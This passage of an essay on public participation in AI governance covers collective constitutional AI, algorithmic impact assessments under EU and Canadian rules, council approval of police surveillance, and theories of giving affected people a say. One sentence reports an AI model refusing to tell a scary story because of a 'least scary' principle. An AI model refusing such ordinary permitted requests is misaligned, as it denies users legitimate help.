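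Critics reply that publishing rules does not give a company the authority to make them. A Lawfare article points out that AI constitutions do not come from a democratic process and that no independent body settles disputes about what they mean. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) argues that AI systems' growing power over people is legitimate only if the public helps design and limit those systems. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the California Law Review, adds that a very thorough company constitution can make open political questions look settled.

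This last objection seems overstated, because a detailed public document also gives critics more to dispute than a vague or secret one. The lack of an outside judge is more serious. If a community thinks Claude violates its own constitution, Anthropic decides whether the complaint is right and what to do about it.

Tech Policy Press' *Earning a social license for transformative AI* proposes a council of randomly selected citizens that would choose a small set of acceptable constitutions. A company would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts. This would raise public participation to the level Arnstein called delegated power, but the council would have less influence over companies that don't want government business. The council would also be another sample of the general public, so it might include no one from a small affected group.

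### What the changes cost and whether they last

Training on public input barely affected a model's general ability in the one experiment that tested this well. In Collective Constitutional AI, the model trained on public input answered 72.3% of questions correctly on a broad knowledge test and 85.6% on a math test, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the standard model, which was trained on Anthropic's principles. People who talked with both found them about equally helpful but rated the standard model slightly better at avoiding harm, by a margin equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons.

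When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it was real, while the standard model declined to give a view. But the public constitution included a principle favoring the answer that is "least scary", and the public model refused to tell a scary story about death, although the standard model told one. Participants who liked the principle may not have foreseen this refusal. Showing participants sample answers before the vote, as Huang and colleagues suggest for future projects, could reveal such problems.

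These examples don't show that the model followed all 75 principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely models trained this way follow individual principles. In its tests, models were better at following principles that discourage bad behavior than those that encourage good behavior. More than half of the public constitution's principles encourage good behavior, so the parts that most distinguished it from the company's version may also have been the hardest to train.

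There is even less evidence from everyday use. The bias test used prepared questions, and the raters were Americans paid by a contractor to compare models. Neither the test nor the ratings could show whether a disabled person got better help with a benefits claim a year later. To find out, researchers would have to follow members of an affected group as they used the model for real tasks, and compare their results before and after the change.

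A company can also undo a change at any time. Anthropic added the principle on disability rights when Claude's constitution was a list of separate principles, then replaced the whole list with the current constitution in 2026. The new text may produce equal or better treatment of disabled people, but the participants who supported the original principle had no vote on replacing it. The constitution also doesn't fully cover some of Anthropic's specialized models, so even a permanent rule might not apply to every model.

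Developers release new models every few months, and each can behave differently under the same rules. A community that wins a change therefore needs a way to check each release. It could write a fixed set of tests based on the harms its members have experienced and ask the developer to publish the results for every new model. That would take money and the developer's cooperation, but it would let people check whether a promise still held without trusting the developer's description of its own values.

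## Can affected communities influence where and on whom AI is used?

People have more ways to challenge how an AI system is used than to challenge the values its developer trains into it, especially when a public body uses the system. Residents and civil rights groups have stopped a few systems. But most official procedures only require an agency to describe the people a system might harm, not to talk to them. At the leading AI laboratories, no affected group has a guaranteed say in whether a model is released.

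### Impact statements for algorithms

In *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, Selbst (2017) proposed that police departments write an algorithmic impact statement before adopting software that predicts where crimes will happen or who will be involved. He modeled it on the environmental impact statements that federal agencies prepare. A department would compare reasonable alternatives, including buying nothing. It would also explain its design choices and measure how well each version works and how its effects differ across racial groups. Selbst wants departments to do this before they spend any money, because an official who has already paid for a system will be reluctant to abandon it.

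Under Selbst's proposal, residents could comment first on what the study should cover and then on the draft, and the department would have to answer their objections. Unlike federal environmental law, the proposal would let judges review the decision itself as well as the paperwork, though they could not simply replace the department's judgment with their own. This is partly because people disagree about what fairness requires. Residents of a high-crime neighborhood may want more police, even though that would also mean more arrests. Selbst thinks a town is more likely to settle that question than a national rule.

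The statement would also include plans to reduce harm. Police in Chicago originally planned to offer social services to people on a list of those likely to be involved in crime, but they used the list to choose people for closer surveillance. A written promise of services would have helped only if somebody could enforce it.

Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed a similar process for public agencies in general. After the comment period, people could formally challenge an agency's assessment, and the agency would have to renew it over time.

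Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) compares five older kinds of impact assessment and concludes that accountability requires one party to explain its conduct to a separate party that can question it, judge it and impose consequences. A company that reviews its own software fills both roles. In 2018, after more than half a million Rohingya had fled Myanmar, Facebook hired consultants to assess its role in the violence there. The consultants interviewed about 60 people, but their report never used the word "refugee", and nobody could make Facebook act on it.

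*Assembling Accountability* also lists ways that consultation fails. Officials may hold it only because they have to, or expect people to do unpaid work. Some people can't afford to take part, and others don't know that a system could harm them.

Legal standing, the right to bring a case, can make an assessment harder to ignore. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) points out that someone harmed by a federal agency's acceptance of an environmental impact statement can sue, and argues that such relationships matter more than the document's contents. Without them, an assessment can even help the project it was meant to scrutinize. Data & Society's *Measuring Justice* describes an impact statement for an oil pipeline that covered wildlife but did not fully examine the effects on Inuit life. The pipeline's supporters then used the statement to justify building it.

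### Europe's assessment, step by step

The European Union's AI Act requires some organizations to assess how a high-risk AI system would affect people's fundamental rights before using it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, the duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, lenders that use AI to judge creditworthiness, and insurers that use it to price life or health insurance. Most private employers that screen job applicants with AI would not have to do this assessment.

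Suppose a city welfare office wants software that scores benefit claims for the risk of fraud. European Commission's *Article 27* and *Article 27 fundamental rights impact assessment for high risk AI systems* set out six things the office must describe:

| What the law requires | What the office might write |
|---|---|
| How it will use the system | Staff investigate the claims with the highest scores |
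| For how long and how often | On every new claim for two years |
| Who is likely to be affected | Claimants, especially single parents and recent migrants |
| The specific risks of harm | False accusations and late payments |
| Human oversight | A caseworker checks each high score |
| What happens if harm occurs | A manager corrects errors, and claimants can complain |

The office then notifies the national regulator, but does not need its approval. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, a passage explaining the law's purpose, says only that the office "could involve" representatives of the people affected. The office could therefore complete all six steps without speaking to any claimants, who might have warned that seasonal work makes an honest person's income look suspicious, or that the office often sends letters to old addresses. Only the last step has to give claimants a voice, and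 by then the software may already have harmed them.

The duty applies to the first use of a system, and in similar cases the office can rely on an earlier assessment. That saves work, but two cities that use the same software may have very different claimants.

This duty was due to start in August 2026, but the European Union amended the AI Act that year and postponed it to December 2, 2027. According to EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a critique by European digital rights groups, public authorities have until August 2, 2030 for systems already on the market. The welfare office could therefore run an older program for nearly three more years without an assessment.

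The amendment also lets an organization reuse parts of its data protection assessment. EDRi worries that some organizations will submit that document and skip the rest. This would break the law, which allows reuse only where the earlier document already meets a requirement. A data protection assessment might not mention a missed rent payment, for example, so someone has to check for such gaps. National human rights bodies could do so, but under the amendment they generally have to request documents through the AI regulator unless another law gives them direct access.

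### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments have to assess systems that make or help make administrative decisions. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about efforts to reduce it. The answers determine the system's impact level, from 1 to 4. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish the final results before using the system and to notify people before decisions. Projects at level 2 or above also need a review by experts, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*.

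The score affects how much protection people get. If a department earns at least 80% of the points for reducing risk, its system's risk score is cut by 15%. A system with a score of 55% would then drop below 50%, which moves it from level 3 to level 2, where software can make the final decision without a person. Consulting outsiders earns some of the points for reducing risk, but the department fills in the questionnaire itself and chooses whom to consult. Publication at least lets an outside group notice a doubtful answer before the system harms anyone.

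### Questions for auditors

Rakova and Dobbe offer broader questions, which auditors could add to either kind of assessment. The questions cover a system's effects on daily life, on communities and their identity, and on the natural world. The table applies some of them to the welfare example.

| Question | What it might reveal |
|---|---|
| Does the system change people's access to water, food or energy? | A family that loses its benefit can't pay for heating |
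| Whose knowledge counts? | Claimants can explain patterns that the software treats as fraud |
| What power do communities have over the audit or design? | Claimants could choose which errors the auditor tests for |
| How do the effects of the computing vary between places? | People near a data center breathe its generators' exhaust |
| Who can see the data about those effects? | The city may not know where the software runs |
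| What resources exist to investigate or regulate the system? | Claimants may have no lawyer or technical expert |

Other questions cover whether a system could affect people displaced by disasters, and whether its infrastructure threatens forests or wildlife. Together, the questions cover both the people the software scores and the people who live beside the computers, whereas the European assessment covers only how the office uses the software.

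The questions help more with finding problems than with deciding what to do about them, and no answer would require an agency to stop. Rakova and Dobbe cite a survey of 189 people who lead or work on algorithmic audits. The respondents' biggest difficulties were getting organizations to agree to an audit and the lack of enforcement, neither of which more thorough questions would solve.

Another suggestion is that communities develop their own audits. A community that owns something a developer needs can also set conditions on its use. Māori in New Zealand, for example, created a license that requires any benefits from their data to return to the community it came from. This gives them some control over how others use that data, but a person can't withhold data that a bank already has and uses to score them.

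### City councils and police technology

More than 20 American cities and counties require elected officials to approve police surveillance technology. Typically, the police department writes a policy and a report on the likely effects, the council holds a public hearing and votes, and the department reports back each year. Residents can therefore speak to officials who have the power to reject the technology, which neither the Canadian nor the European assessment guarantees.

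There seems to be no national count of how often councils refuse, but in two prominent cases, San Diego in 2023 and Oakland in 2025, the council approved a network of license plate cameras that the city's own privacy advisers opposed. Researchers can't judge whether these laws work from votes alone, because police may drop or narrow plans they expect the council to reject. They would need to compare the original proposals with what each city bought.

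A council's refusal does not always stop a technology from being used. Denver's council unanimously rejected a contract extension for license plate cameras in May 2025, but the mayor's administration kept the cameras running under an extension that did not need the council's approval. Voters can also weaken laws that require approval for surveillance technology. In March 2024, San Francisco voters let police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before seeking approval. Giving the public more control therefore does not always reduce surveillance, contrary to what some critics assume. Because the whole city voted, the result does not show what the most heavily policed neighborhoods wanted.

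A ban is harder to evade. In June 2020, Santa Cruz became the first US city to ban predictive policing. Los Angeles police had stopped using the crime prediction program PredPol that spring after years of local resistance, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*. The Los Angeles police chief blamed the pandemic's effect on the budget, so resistance was not the only cause. But years of protest had made the program hard to defend, and an official review in 2019 could not determine whether it reduced crime.

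### A court ruling and a workers' veto

In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague stopped the Dutch government from using SyRI, a system that combined records on taxes, benefits, housing and other matters to identify people who might be committing fraud. The authorities had used it in poorer neighborhoods. Civil rights groups brought the case, and the country's largest trade union joined them. The court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life, partly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The government did not appeal.

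Standing to sue was crucial to that case. The authorities did not tell people that SyRI had flagged them, so few could have proved they were victims. Organizations could sue anyway because Dutch law allows them to act on behalf of a wider interest. In a country that requires each plaintiff to show a personal injury, the secrecy that made SyRI objectionable might also have prevented a lawsuit.

Where German employees have elected a works council, their employer needs its agreement to introduce technology that can monitor their behavior or performance. If the two sides can't agree, an arbitration panel decides. This is at least partnership on Arnstein's ladder. It works because the employees belong to one organization and already have representatives, while the customers whom the same company scores with AI have no such council.

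Even this right has limits with general-purpose AI. In 2024 a labor court in Hamburg ruled that a works council could not block a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The court did not treat this as monitoring because the employer could not see what staff typed.

### Who decides whether to release a model

When a laboratory releases a model, it decides for many places at once. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the most severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. The group makes recommendations, company leaders decide, and the board can reverse their decision.

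Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has given the final decision to the chief executive and a designated safety officer, who inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A February 2026 revision added regular risk reports and, in some cases, review by outside experts. The trust can choose a majority of the board, and its members have no financial stake in the company. That makes it more independent than a committee of employees, but the public does not elect them, and none has to come from a group that AI has harmed.

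Neither policy guarantees affected groups a place in the decision or lets them formally object to a release. Government institutes in the United States and Britain, which answer to the public, have tested some models before release under voluntary agreements. Their findings may persuade a company to wait, but the agreements don't give the institutes a veto. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to get permission before a release.

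Companies have good reasons to keep some of this work confidential, since a public hearing on how a model could help someone make a pathogen would be dangerous. The argument for confidentiality is weaker for other harms, such as bias, which a group of disabled people or benefit claimants could test for without learning anything about weapons. The company could then publish its answer to their objections.

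Customers have sometimes persuaded a company to reverse a decision, but only paying customers have this kind of leverage. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, users attached to the older model protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers within days.

### Notice, standing, power and remedy

The table compares what people can do in each case. Notice means learning about a system before it is used, and a remedy is a way to repair harm afterward.

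| Decision | Notice | Standing | Who can stop it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU public body, once the duty applies | A summary in a public database, but not for police or migration systems | Complaint to the regulator, or a lawsuit under national law | The agency, regulator or a court | Complaint, and often a right to an explanation |
| Canadian federal department | Published assessment and notice before decisions | Court review of a decision | The department or a court | Appeal routes the department must explain |
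| Police in a city with an approval law | Public hearing | Some laws let residents sue | The council | Usually a court order, if the law allows one |
| Monitoring of German workers | Through the works council | The works council's own legal rights | The works council, subject to arbitration | Labor court |
| Release by a laboratory | Usually at release | No special right to object | The company or its board, and sometimes a government | Lawsuit after harm |

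People can't challenge a system they have never heard of, so their influence depends heavily on notice. But if they have no power to stop the system, they may predict a harm and still be unable to prevent it. Of these arrangements, only the works council lets representatives of those affected hold up a system themselves.

The remedies in the table are all weak, because an explanation or a corrected decision doesn't compensate people for losses such as late fees on rent. An agency could set aside money for such losses before it starts using a system, much as environmental approvals can require a developer to fund restoration. This would also give the agency a reason to count its errors.

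### When a model has no single place of impact

An incinerator operates at a fixed site, but people can use a general-purpose model to write a poem in Lagos and rank job applicants in Lyon on the same afternoon. Its developer can't predict every use, so an assessment before release could be endless or too vague to help anyone. *Assembling Accountability* acknowledges part of the problem, noting that the effects of algorithms are widely distributed, uneven and hard to trace to a cause.

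Rakova and Dobbe recommend assessing each serious use of AI where it happens. The European law partly does this, since a welfare office has to assess its fraud scoring but not a chatbot that suggests lunch menus. Under American environmental law, an agency can study a whole program first and then write a narrower statement for each site. Similarly, a developer could test a model for faults that would appear anywhere, such as dialect bias, and each organization could examine its own use.

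This requires the developer to share what it knows. Under the amended AI Act, if another organization turns a system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply documentation, describe known failures and give access for testing. But a provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating that nobody should use its system for high-risk purposes. That exemption is reasonable if customers obey, but if a welfare office ignores the warning, its claimants are subject to a system that the office may be unable to test properly.

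Separate assessments can also miss a pattern. Suppose 200 employers use the same model, and at each one it wrongly rejects five qualified applicants who write in a nonstandard dialect. Each employer may see its five rejections as chance, even though the total is 1,000. Monitoring after release could reveal the pattern if the employers reported errors in the same format. The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them, but the 2026 amendment replaced plans for a binding template with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2027. Companies will have more freedom to fit monitoring to their products, but outsiders may find the results harder to combine.

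Some harms are predictable enough that lawmakers can regulate them without knowing where they will occur. The amendment bans the sale of AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban applies if producing such images is the system's purpose, or if it is a foreseeable and repeatable result that the provider has not taken adequate steps to prevent. The provider can test whether the system makes such images even though the victims could live anywhere.

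Monitoring is least useful for a catastrophe, because the first recorded failure could be the disaster itself. It is also of little use for models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can't recall the copies. In both cases, people would need a way to object before release, when they currently have the least influence.

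## Should those most affected have more say than everyone else?

The people most affected by a decision should usually have more say in it. If every vote counts equally, people who could lose a great deal have little protection when most voters have almost nothing at stake. But more say need not mean a veto, and the case for one is strong for only a few kinds of decision. Philosophers have mostly discussed this question with governments in mind. AI makes it harder, because the people a system harms may live anywhere and a private company often makes the decision.

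### Who has a claim to be heard at all

The all-affected principle holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to the Roman law maxim "What touches all similarly must be approved by all". The political scientist Robert Dahl thought it was probably the best general rule of inclusion anyone would find, but he saw that it had awkward implications. One was that people who pay more tax might deserve more say. A friend in Latin America told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in US elections, since the results affected them so much.

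In 2007 the philosopher Robert Goodin argued that the principle extends further, to everyone whom any possible outcome of a decision might affect. His reason was that we can't know whom a decision will affect until we know the outcome, which depends on who takes part in deciding. Under his rule, people in a neighboring state could have a say in a county board's choice between a data center and a park, because the board could also have considered a gas plant whose exhaust would cross the state line. On this reasoning, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote, through representatives, on nearly everything. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) added that even an ideal democracy should limit what people vote on, though not who votes.

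A principle that includes everyone doesn't help decide whom to invite to a hearing. The all-subjected principle gives a shorter list, because it includes only people whom an authority can compel to obey. But it would give no say to the Memphis residents who breathe exhaust from Southaven, because Mississippi's laws don't bind them at home. It would also give no say to a tenant whose landlord screens applicants with a company's chatbot, because the company's rules for the chatbot don't legally bind anyone outside the company. In *The boundary problem in democratic theory*, Song rejects both principles and argues that the state should set the boundary, because democracy depends on political equality and solidarity, which states can sustain, but this wouldn't give the Memphis residents a say either.

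Still, being affected by a decision can't be enough by itself to give someone a say in it. Robert Nozick gives the example of four men who propose to the same woman. Her answer affects all of them deeply, but none of them should get a vote on it. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* makes the related objection that arguments from the principle don't properly explain what is wrong with being affected. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All Affected Principle* narrows the claim to essential interests in developing oneself and directing one's own life. Dirty air and a wrongful arrest would affect those interests, but a spoiled view probably would not.

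Fung and Gray also describe a more modest use of the principle, as a tripwire. If a decision harms someone's important interests and that person has no influence over it, something may be wrong, and we should investigate. This seems the most defensible version, though it leaves open how much influence anyone should have.

### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010), in *Democracy and Proportionality*, propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it, so someone with no stake gets no power. A person's stake is how much the decision could affect how well their life goes, financially or otherwise. Feeling strongly about an issue does not give someone a stake in it. Equal votes are right for a national election because citizens' stakes in it are roughly equal.

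Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that equal votes can be disrespectful if people who hardly care about an issue can impose a heavy loss on someone else. They also argue that people control their own lives better when they have the most power over what affects them most.

They add a mathematical argument. Let *I*(*x*) measure how well option *x* serves a person's interests, and let *f* be a function that gives extra weight to gains and losses for people who are badly off. In a choice between *x* and *y*, that person's vote has a weight equal to the size of the difference

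*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))

If each person's votes match what they stand to gain or lose, and everyone votes for the option that serves them better, the winner is the option with the higher total of *f* across all voters. The votes for *x* add up to what its supporters would gain from it, and the votes for *y* add up to what the others would lose if *x* won. Officials still have to hold the vote, because they may know that a power plant matters a great deal to its neighbors without knowing whether the neighbors want it.

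Suppose a county of 10,000 people is deciding whether to approve a data center with its own gas turbines. The stakes here are invented, in points:

| Group | People | Stake of each | Prefers | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbors | 500 | 20 | Refusal | 10,000 |
| Rest of the county | 9,500 | 1 | Approval | 9,500 |
| People downwind in other states | 200,000 | 0.01 | Refusal | 2,000 |
| Customers elsewhere | 1,000,000 | 0.005 | Approval | 5,000 |

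With one vote each, the county approves the data center by 9,500 to 500. Weighting the county's votes by stake makes refusal win, 10,000 to 9,500. Extending the weighted vote to everyone makes approval win, 14,500 to 12,000. But if the neighbors are already in poor health and *f* multiplies their losses by 1.5, refusal wins by 17,000 to 14,500. Whether the principle favors the neighbors therefore depends on whom the county counts and how much priority it gives to people who are worse off.

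The outcome also depends on which options are on the ballot. If filters and quieter fans would spare each neighbor 15 of the 20 points, the neighbors' votes would carry a total weight of 7,500 points in a choice between the original plan and the improved one. The improved plan would win unless it made everyone else worse off by more than that in total. Weighting votes therefore can't correct for the power of whoever decides whether the improved plan is on the ballot.

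The chatbot rule that keeps answers short, at the expense of migrants who ask about benefits, is harder to assess. If it saves each of 99 million users time worth 50 cents a year, while one million migrants each face a 2% chance of losing $1,000, the total gain is $49.5 million and the expected loss is $20 million. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey want to measure effects on people's lives, and losing $1,000 can lead to eviction for a poor family. If each dollar matters three times as much to the migrants, their loss counts as 60 million, which is more than the other users' gain of 49.5 million.

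To do this calculation, the developer would need to know how many users are migrants, how often they ask about benefits and what a wrong answer does to them. It may not have good figures for any of these, and it would have a financial interest in the result. An outsider would also find the calculation harder to check than one for a data center, where they can at least count the houses nearby.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't insist on exact proportions but care mainly that people with more at stake have more power. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, compare this approach with a proposal by Goodin and Ana Tanasoca to give everyone the same total voting power, which each person could divide among decisions. Their proposal would remove the need to measure stakes. But someone who lived near three polluters and faced fraud checks would have to split their votes four ways, while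 a person with one grievance could use all their votes on it. People with the largest cumulative burdens would therefore have the least power over each one.

### A voice, a vote and a veto

A voice is a right to be heard and answered, a vote is a share in the decision, and a veto is the power to stop it.

The strongest well-known standard is free, prior and informed consent, which the United Nations set out in its 2007 declaration on the rights of indigenous peoples. People must give their consent without pressure, before a project goes ahead, and knowing what it would do. A people gives or refuses consent collectively, through its own institutions. Under the declaration, states should not relocate indigenous peoples or allow hazardous materials on their land without this consent. For other projects, states must consult them to obtain it, and governments disagree about whether that gives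 indigenous peoples a veto. The United States said in 2010 that it understood the standard to require meaningful consultation but not necessarily agreement.

The case for indigenous consent rests on history as well as on how much indigenous peoples stand to lose. Many of them governed their land before the present states existed, and those states often took it by force or broke treaties over it. People in a suburb beside a proposed data center can't make that argument, however much the noise would affect them. The argument applies when a company wants to build on indigenous land, and arguably when a company wants recordings of an indigenous language to train a model.

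Proportional power also supports a veto when one person's stake is far larger than anyone else's. Brighouse and Fleurbaey use this idea to explain basic rights, since other people should not get to vote on what you believe or whether someone may beat you. Similarly, a real person's consent should decide whether AI may be used to generate a sexual image of them, even if a million users would enjoy the image.

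Guerrero's *Power Inversion Democracy* points out that individual vetoes could make it impossible to act at all when many people have large stakes. A veto also favors the status quo. If one resident could block a new power plant with filters, the whole neighborhood might have to keep living beside an old one without them.

### The case against democratizing AI

*Against “Democratizing AI”* (Himmelreich, 2022) opposes involving more people in more decisions about AI. Public participation takes time and money, so it needs a justification, such as an institution coercing people or having pervasive effects on their lives. Himmelreich thinks AI itself does neither. A court that uses software was coercive before it adopted the software, and it already answers to the public. More participation would overlap with existing government and demand time and money that the worst-off people lack. He also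 considers it the wrong response to injustice, since a majority could vote for a biased fraud program, for example. He would prefer to make the agencies that carry out public decisions more democratic.

Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) reply in *Beyond Participatory AI* that people can't opt out of AI because hospitals, banks and courts now depend on it so much. They call this coercion in a broader sense. That sense seems too broad, because it would also cover dependence on electricity and spreadsheets.

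*A Relational Justification of AI Democratization* (Wielinga and Buijsman, 2024) gives a better reply to the claim that existing government is enough. Laws leave many choices open. A law requiring watermarks on AI output, for instance, doesn't settle whether employers may replace translators with AI. In the Netherlands, civil servants have often developed municipal algorithms without any decision by elected politicians.

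Wielinga and Buijsman also argue that hearing people out matters even if it doesn't change the result. They describe an experiment in which letting groups discuss and change an algorithm's division of goods made the process seem fairer, although 80% of the groups changed nothing. This is evidence only about how fair a process feels, and they acknowledge another explanation, that participants may have found out that the algorithm's division was already the best one.

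Himmelreich is persuasive about the burden of asking everyone about everything. His objections are much weaker against a panel of claimants at a welfare office that uses software to look for fraud. The office is coercive by his own standard, and paying 15 claimants to serve would cost little compared with thousands of false accusations. The panel would also make the agency more democratic, which he wants.

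### Local refusal and delay

Local power to refuse data centers can deprive other people of a benefit. If every county refused them, patients might lose a medical AI system that could have saved their lives, even though each refusal looked reasonable on its own. That is a good reason to take distant beneficiaries into account, but their stake in any one site is usually small. If the company can build elsewhere at about the same cost, a patient in Chicago loses almost nothing when one county refuses, while the site's neighbors still have just as much at stake.

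Neighbors have the stronger claim to decide where a data center goes and how much noise and pollution it may produce, while the wider public has the stronger claim to decide how many data centers the country builds. If neighbors refuse a project, the developer may move it to a community with less power to resist, so states also need minimum standards that apply everywhere.

Delay is a more serious objection for the most advanced AI. If a careful laboratory consults the public for a year while a careless rival releases its model, the public could end up with less safety and no more influence. In *Four Approaches to Democratizing AI*, Siddarth criticizes the assumption that progress, participation and safety must be traded off against one another, and argues that society needs all three. But needing all three doesn't remove the conflict. A laboratory can reduce it by consulting people about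 general rules in advance instead of starting again with every release. In an emergency, somebody should be able to stop a system at once and hear objections afterward.

Most decisions about AI are not part of such a race. For example, a welfare office has no competitor that would overtake it if it spent three months talking to claimants.

### Who speaks for the group, and on what terms

The people who claim to represent a community may have appointed themselves. An advocacy group may follow its donors or its angriest members, and the people it claims to represent can't easily correct it if they are scattered and have never met. Wielinga and Buijsman note that a group may accept elected representatives more readily, while representatives chosen by lottery may resemble the group more closely. A welfare office can hold a lottery because it has a list of claimants, but nobody has a complete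 list of the people a hiring model has rejected at hundreds of companies.

An unelected organization can reasonably have a right to testify or sue, because an objection can be valid whoever makes it. But to vote on other people's behalf, it needs some authority from them.

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warn that companies can use participation as free labor or as cover for decisions they have already made. People already improve AI systems without pay, for instance by labeling pictures to prove they are human. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, offer an alternative and pay those who take part. They also point out that a company may consult one community and then sell the product in places where it has consulted no one.

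Paying participants means a company no longer gets their labor for free, but it can still ignore what they say and use the consultation as cover. Maas and Moreno Inglés argue that real control would require, among other things, that participants be able to refuse a system altogether. None of the public exercises that Anthropic and OpenAI ran gave participants that power. Requiring it of every consultation seems too strict, because advice can be useful if the organizer is honest that it is only advice. But the organizer should then publish each recommendation and what was done about it, so that participants can tell whether they had any effect.

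### People who cannot attend

Some of the people with large stakes don't exist yet. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give these people's share of power to trustees, meaning whoever is most likely to represent their interests correctly. For future generations, they suggest the whole electorate. That is weak protection when today's voters want cheap electricity and later generations would bear the environmental harm. A 2015 law in Wales created a commissioner for future generations, who reviews public bodies' plans and makes recommendations but can't block anything. A trustee should probably have no more power than this, because nobody can ask future people whether the trustee is right.

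Tännsjö argues in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* that we can't affect people who live several generations from now, so the all-affected principle doesn't require us to include them. A related puzzle is that large decisions change who meets and has children, and therefore which people are born, so those people can't say that another decision would have left them better off. Even if both arguments are correct, they exclude few of the harms at issue here. Warren County's contaminated soil stayed in the ground for about two decades, well within the lifetime of a child born when it arrived.

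Users abroad usually can't vote in the country that regulates the developer. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) raises the question of whether individuals or states should be represented in choosing principles for AI. If each state had one vote, Tuvalu would count as much as India, and governments would speak for minorities they persecute. Speakers of small languages could always be outvoted if each person had one vote instead.

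Miller argues in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* that we should settle three questions together: who decides, where the decision applies, and which issues it covers. That suggests that different groups should decide different rules for a model. Kenyans should have the most influence over how a chatbot answers questions about Kenyan land disputes, while setting a rule on helping with biological weapons requires representatives from everywhere.

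### What residents know that experts miss

Affected people can also improve a decision because they know things that experts don't. Gwen Ottinger, who studies science and environmental justice, has written about people living beside refineries and chemical plants in Louisiana. They used plastic buckets fitted with sampling bags to collect air when the smell was bad. Official standards mostly used averages over a day or a year, which can hide a few very bad hours. Experts objected that a sample lasting minutes couldn't show a violation of a long-term standard. The experts were right, but the residents were asking whether the standard measured the right thing.

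In *Changing Knowledge, Local Knowledge, and Knowledge Gaps* (2013), Ottinger adds that much of this knowledge appears only after a facility opens. People can't give fully informed consent to a hazard that nobody has studied yet, so they need further chances to consent or object as evidence comes in. The argument is even stronger for AI, because a developer can change a model after a community has accepted it. Welfare claimants, too, may need months to learn which honest behavior the software flags as suspicious.

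People can't learn everything about a harm by experiencing it. Residents can't smell nitrogen dioxide at the levels usual in outdoor air, and a claimant who sees only one score can't tell whether the program is biased. Living near a turbine doesn't show residents whether a filter will work either. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, because knowing how to achieve a goal doesn't give anyone the right to choose that goal for others. They think experts should have more influence only by persuading people.

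*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) similarly separates the technical problem of making a model follow rules from the moral problem of choosing them. The two are often mixed together. For example, choosing the match threshold in a police face search, which looks like a technical setting, means deciding how much risk to innocent people is acceptable in order to find more suspects. Experts can estimate the risk and how many more suspects would be found, but that doesn't entitle them to make the trade-off alone.

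### Which kind of say fits which decision

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) emphasizes that collective control depends on who takes part at which stage and how their input affects the outcome. The arguments for and against giving affected people more power support different answers for different decisions:

| Decision | Who should have the most say | In what form |
|---|---|---|
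| Building on indigenous land | The people whose land it is | Veto |
| Making a sexual image of a real person | That person | Veto |
| A data center's site and pollution limits | Neighbors and people downwind | Votes through representatives, within state standards |
| Scoring people for welfare fraud | Claimants, alongside elected officials | Voting seats on a panel, and a right to sue |
| A chatbot's general rules | The public where people use it, with extra seats for groups it harms | Votes on the rules, after expert advice |
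| Releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe | Everyone, about equally | A public body that can refuse |
| Whether a filter or safety test works | No group | Expert evidence that others can challenge |

Claimants should not have a veto over fraud scoring, because taxpayers and other claimants have a stake in it too. A good program could catch real fraud and pay honest people sooner. But claimants should have enough votes to influence the decision, since a false accusation can harm them far more than one case of fraud harms any taxpayer.

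*Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) includes the safety standards that a model must meet before release among the decisions that may call for democratic control. If a model could kill people anywhere, everyone's stake is large and roughly equal, so giving people power in proportion to their stake comes close to one person, one vote. People already harmed by pollution or biased software would have no more say over that decision than anyone else, but they would have more than they do now. Only an agreement between countries could include everyone at risk. A national regulator that can refuse a release would leave out most of the world, but it would at least answer to some of the people at risk.
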